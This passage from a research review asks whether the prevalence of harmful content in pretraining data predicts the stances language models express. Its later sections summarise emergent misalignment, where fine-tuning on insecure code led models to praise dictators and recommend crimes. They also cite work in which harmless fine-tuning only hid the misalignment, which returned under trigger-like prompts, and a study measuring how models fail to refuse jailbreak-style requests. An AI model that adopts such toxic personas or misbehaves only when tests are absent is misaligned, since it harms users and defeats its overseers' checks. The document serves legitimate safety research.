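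Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied attribution to animal welfare, a subject on which people hold strong values. They studied 118 passages that a volunteer group, which includes Gnauck, had added to Wikipedia to draw attention to the subject. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on these passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then used MAGIC to rank all 236 by their influence on questions about animal welfare. The volunteers' passages took all of the top ten places in each of five training runs, compared with four to six for general questions about the same companies and people.

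This shows that text about animal welfare influences predictions about animal welfare, but not that it changes a model's stance. The random passages were about other subjects, so passages defending factory farms might have ranked just as highly. Brazilek and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text, not how it responded in conversation. The order of the top passages changed between runs on the same data. *GRASP* (2026), another method for pretraining data, also warns against treating a score as definitive evidence that one document caused a behaviour.

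### Influence has yet to meet prevalence

No published study seems to have traced a harmful stance through the whole pretraining corpus of a large model. Coalson and colleagues traced toxicity through an entire corpus, but a small one. Chang and colleagues covered all 160 billion tokens of C4, but mainly studied facts, with some examples from reasoning, arithmetic and open-ended writing. The research on bad advice and animal welfare used a few thousand documents at most.

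Computing time is part of the reason. Coalson and colleagues estimated that scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one high-end chip. They reduced this to 7.5 hours with faster arithmetic and a smaller model. At the faster rate, scoring the 2.3 trillion tokens of Dolma would take about two years on one chip, or a week on 100. A large laboratory could do this, but the scores would come from a very small model.

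No study seems to have compared influence with prevalence across many stances, either. Ceron and colleagues linked the balance of political text to models' answers without estimating the influence of any document. Chang and colleagues came closest, sorting their results by how often each fact appeared in C4. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times, nearly 40% of the most influential documents stated the fact. The share was lower for facts that appeared more than 10,000 times.

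Researchers could use disputed claims in a public corpus to test whether weighting documents by influence predicts elicitation better than counting them. For each claim, they would count the supporting documents and calculate the support ratio with and without influence weights, then check which of the three measures best predicted the elicitation rate. They should trace the log-odds of "yes" against "no", because influences that raise both answers equally, such as familiarity with the topic, would then cancel out. To check the influence scores, they could remove the most influential supporting documents for some claims, remove random supporting documents for others, and retrain a small model. If both removals had the same effect, the weights would add nothing to a plain count.

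Unlike a count of documents, attribution could also test how a prompt changes which training documents influence the answer. In the earlier example, a question in the slang of a supplement forum raised the forum's weight from 1.5% to 80%. If that account is right, the forum's documents should have a much larger share of the total influence when the question is in slang than when it is in neutral language.

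## How much do later training and chance weaken the link?

Researchers could not predict an assistant's answers from the corpus alone, even if they knew exactly how much each document contributed to a stance. Post-training can make a stance rare in the model's answers without removing what the model learned about it. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same text can behave differently.

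### Making a stance rare without removing it

The effects of pretraining and post-training are easiest to separate in log-odds:

log-odds of a stance in the assistant = log-odds in the base model + shift from post-training

Suppose a base model expresses one harmful stance in 20% of its answers and another, more prevalent in the pretraining data, in 60%. If post-training lowers the log-odds of both by 5, the rates fall to 0.17% and 1.0%. The more prevalent stance is still easier to elicit, but a researcher who samples 100 answers for each would expect to see about one example in total.

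Developers may also work harder to suppress a common harmful stance than an obscure one. If they lower the log-odds of the more prevalent stance by 8 instead of 5, its rate falls to 0.05%, below that of the rarer stance. A study of the assistant alone would then suggest that prevalence makes a stance harder to elicit. A persona prompt that undid these reductions would make the more prevalent stance easier to elicit again, as it was in the base model.

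Further training can help show whether earlier training removed a behaviour or only suppressed it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) trains a model to stop a behaviour, trains it again on other data such as reasoning problems, and measures how much the behaviour returns.

### Traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for traits inside OLMo 3 7B at 17 points during pretraining. They had the model continue text about a character called Alex, described in the prompt as either intending harm or harmless. They subtracted the model's average internal activity for the harmless Alex from its average for the harmful Alex to get a direction for "evil". They then steered the model in this direction and measured how much more evil its text became. They did the same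 for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

The "evil" direction worked after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 12 billion tokens. Directions from early in pretraining could also bring out the traits in the fully post-trained assistant. Training on example answers weakened only the impoliteness direction. The effects of the "evil" and sycophancy directions fell at the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training weakens these traits but does not erase them.

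But the directions changed during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a second model, Apertus 8B, "evil" directions from before the 13-trillion-token point had almost no effect on the assistant. The evidence that traits persist is therefore weakest for "evil", the trait closest to a harmful stance.

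The humour direction developed much later than the "evil" one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to imitate. Either factor could produce this pattern, and the researchers left the role of the training data to future research.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, did compare models with their corpora. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one description, such as calling Italians lazy or diligent, and checked which sentence the model considered more probable. They measured how strongly the words were associated in the corpus as

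association = log [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. At the start of pretraining, these scores didn't predict the preferences of OLMo 2 1B or Pythia 1B. After about 2,000 training steps, both models tended to have stronger stereotyped preferences where the corpus had stronger stereotyped associations. In OLMo 2, the correlation persisted through post-training.

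This is good evidence that a link between word frequencies and a model's preferences can persist after post-training, though the assistant might still reject the stereotype in its own words.

### When post-training sets the stance

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, post-trained OLMo 7B and T5 11B on their own example answers and on each other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models built from the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data. But the groups based on base model were only loosely separated, scoring 0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.028 for groups based on post-training data. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their pretraining text may not explain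 all of the difference between them.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured stances directly in *Value Drifts* and found a much larger effect of post-training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. Training Llama 3 3B on conversations between people and GPT-3.5 raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of that training. Training the same base model on a different set of examples instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

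Further training on standard pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changed stances less, because the two answers tended to express similar views. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs whose answers took different stances, the models' stances did shift. Models pretrained on the same text can therefore end up with quite different default stances. But the researchers did not test personas, so a model that is neutral by default might still express a stance under another prompt.

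These results may differ because ordinary post-training data contains many answers about political topics but few about cognitive biases or word associations. If so, pretraining data should predict a model's answers best on subjects that post-training rarely covers.

Post-training can also bring out differences that earlier tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text. After identical training on example answers, a copy that had finished on safety text refused harmful requests about as often as one that had finished on web text. The same training on comparisons then reduced refusals by 24.0 percentage points in the safety-text copy and 32.2 in the web-text copy.

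The safety text helped only if it came last, so counting safety documents in the whole corpus would not reveal this effect. Training on comparisons also doesn't always make a model safer. The comparisons used here weakened refusals, while those used for OLMo 3 made "evil" harder to bring out.

### Harmful views from unrelated training

Later training can also make harmful stances much easier to elicit. One example is emergent misalignment, the effect behind the bad-advice experiment in the previous section, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader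 set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

The pretraining data was the same before and after fine-tuning, so prevalence can't explain the rise. Prevalence might still affect which harmful views fine-tuning can bring out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a "toxic persona" pattern in models' internal activity. Strengthening this pattern made models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so.

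A small amount of harmless fine-tuning reversed the misalignment in those experiments. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later research in which harmless fine-tuning only hid the problem from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the data that had made them misaligned.

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning relies on characters the model can already represent. He found a set of directions in Qwen2.5 14B that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one, then blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason the misalignment didn't spread. The directions also came from a post-trained model, so they may not have formed in pretraining.

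In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text that might produce such characters. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 internal features that could cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains and stories about domination. The correlation between how often a feature was active in the documents and how much misalignment it could cause was 0.17. With 23 features, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.26 to 0.54, so the result neither establishes nor rules out an effect of prevalence.

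Both the subject of the training text and the way the text presented it affected how often fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on the web documents themselves rarely produced coherent misaligned answers, even after a model had cleaned up the text and added matching questions. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, up to 10.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. The same model gave 4.0% misaligned answers when fine-tuned on questions and answers based on random documents.

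Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did produce broad misalignment with human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. This suggests that a question-and-answer format may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the text. They also compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned and base models question by question. The correlation averaged about 0.30, so the base models' scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores.

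*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied prevalence directly, though only in artificial tasks. Each task had a normal and a misaligned version, and the misaligned version's share of pretraining ranged from 32.5% to 100%. After post-training on the normal versions, the models learned one misaligned task. When that task was easy, misalignment spread to other areas at a rate of 15% to 18%, regardless of the share. When it was hard, the ratio of misalignment in other areas to misalignment on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. Prevalence may therefore matter more for behaviour that is hard to learn.

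*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, so some misaligned answers may not come from a learned character.

### Different models from the same text

A number called a seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its pretraining documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers.

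Models with similar average scores can differ widely on particular subjects. Yahia and colleagues tested the ten largest of these models on stereotypes. Overall scores on one benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points, but scores on stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Some of this variation may be due to the small number of test sentences in certain categories.

Differences due to chance can also look like effects of the data. Yahia and colleagues compared five mixtures of two corpora, with one model for each, and found stereotype scores between 61.0% and 63.5%, with no steady trend across the mixtures. If these models varied between runs as much as the PolyPythias models did, chance alone would produce a range that wide about one time in five.

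Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how data and chance affect refusals. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 data recipes (choices of sources, filters and mixing proportions). They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in different orders, to produce 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests written to get around safeguards. The table shows how closely these rates matched between models, after correction for sampling noise.

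| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

If the influences simply add up, the correlation between two models is roughly the share of variation that comes from what they have in common. On that assumption, about 78% of the variation between requests is common to all the models, 3% comes from the recipe, 17% from the particular pretraining run, and under 2% from the order of the safety training.

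Pretraining runs vary even with the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one run with its original seed, and models from the repeated runs correlated at only 0.844. Tiny differences in how chips calculate can noticeably change the resulting model.

Training text could still matter a lot even though the recipe contributes little, because the recipes share much of their web text and, as the political studies found, different corpora can have very similar balances. If a type of harmful content is equally prevalent in every recipe, its effect would be part of the 78% that all the models share. The study cannot separate that effect from the difficulty of each request or the effects of the shared safety training, which are also part of the 78%.

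The recipe mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse overall, explaining 49% of the variation, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. The estimate for the recipe is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%.

Refusal is also different from stance, since a model can answer a question about an extremist claim by rejecting the claim, or refuse to discuss a claim it would otherwise support. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and a correction based on human checks lowered the average rate of failure to refuse from 53% to 28%. The pattern was similar in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the comparison with large models.

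### How many models does a test need?

Most of the correlational studies in earlier sections compared different stances within a single model. If stances varied between runs as much as refusals did, the reliability of one model's results would be about 0.81. A true correlation of 0.60 with the corpus would be measured as 0.60 × √0.81, or 0.54. For a study of eight policies or 12 health claims, the small number of stances is a bigger problem than the variation between runs.

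That estimate may be too optimistic, because some of the harmful requests were much easier than others for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues removed these shared differences from a subset of the requests. The correlation between models with the same base model then exceeded the correlation between models with only the same recipe by 0.53, up from 0.21. A ranking of stances that are about equally easy to elicit could therefore change considerably in the next run.

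Chance is a bigger problem when researchers compare datasets. When Chang and colleagues picked one model for each of two recipes, the two models ranked in the opposite order to the recipes' averages 23.4% of the time. The table uses their estimates of the variation from recipes, runs and safety training to show how a true correlation of 0.60 between prevalence and elicitation would appear with different numbers of models.

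| Models for each dataset | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One base model, post-trained once | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| One base model, post-trained ten times | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Three base models, each post-trained once | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Ten base models, each post-trained once | 0.91 | 0.57 |

Three pretraining runs provide more evidence than ten rounds of post-training on one base model, because repeating the post-training cannot average out that model's peculiarities.

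When prevalence doesn't predict the assistants' answers, researchers should also test the base models. If it doesn't predict the answers of several base models either, post-training can't be the reason.

The 75 base models are public, so researchers could count stances in the 25 recipes and test the models without any new pretraining. If the recipes have nearly the same balance on a stance, researchers would have to pretrain new models and vary the stance's prevalence themselves. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on one A100 chip. At that rate, five levels of prevalence with three runs each would take about 225,000 hours.
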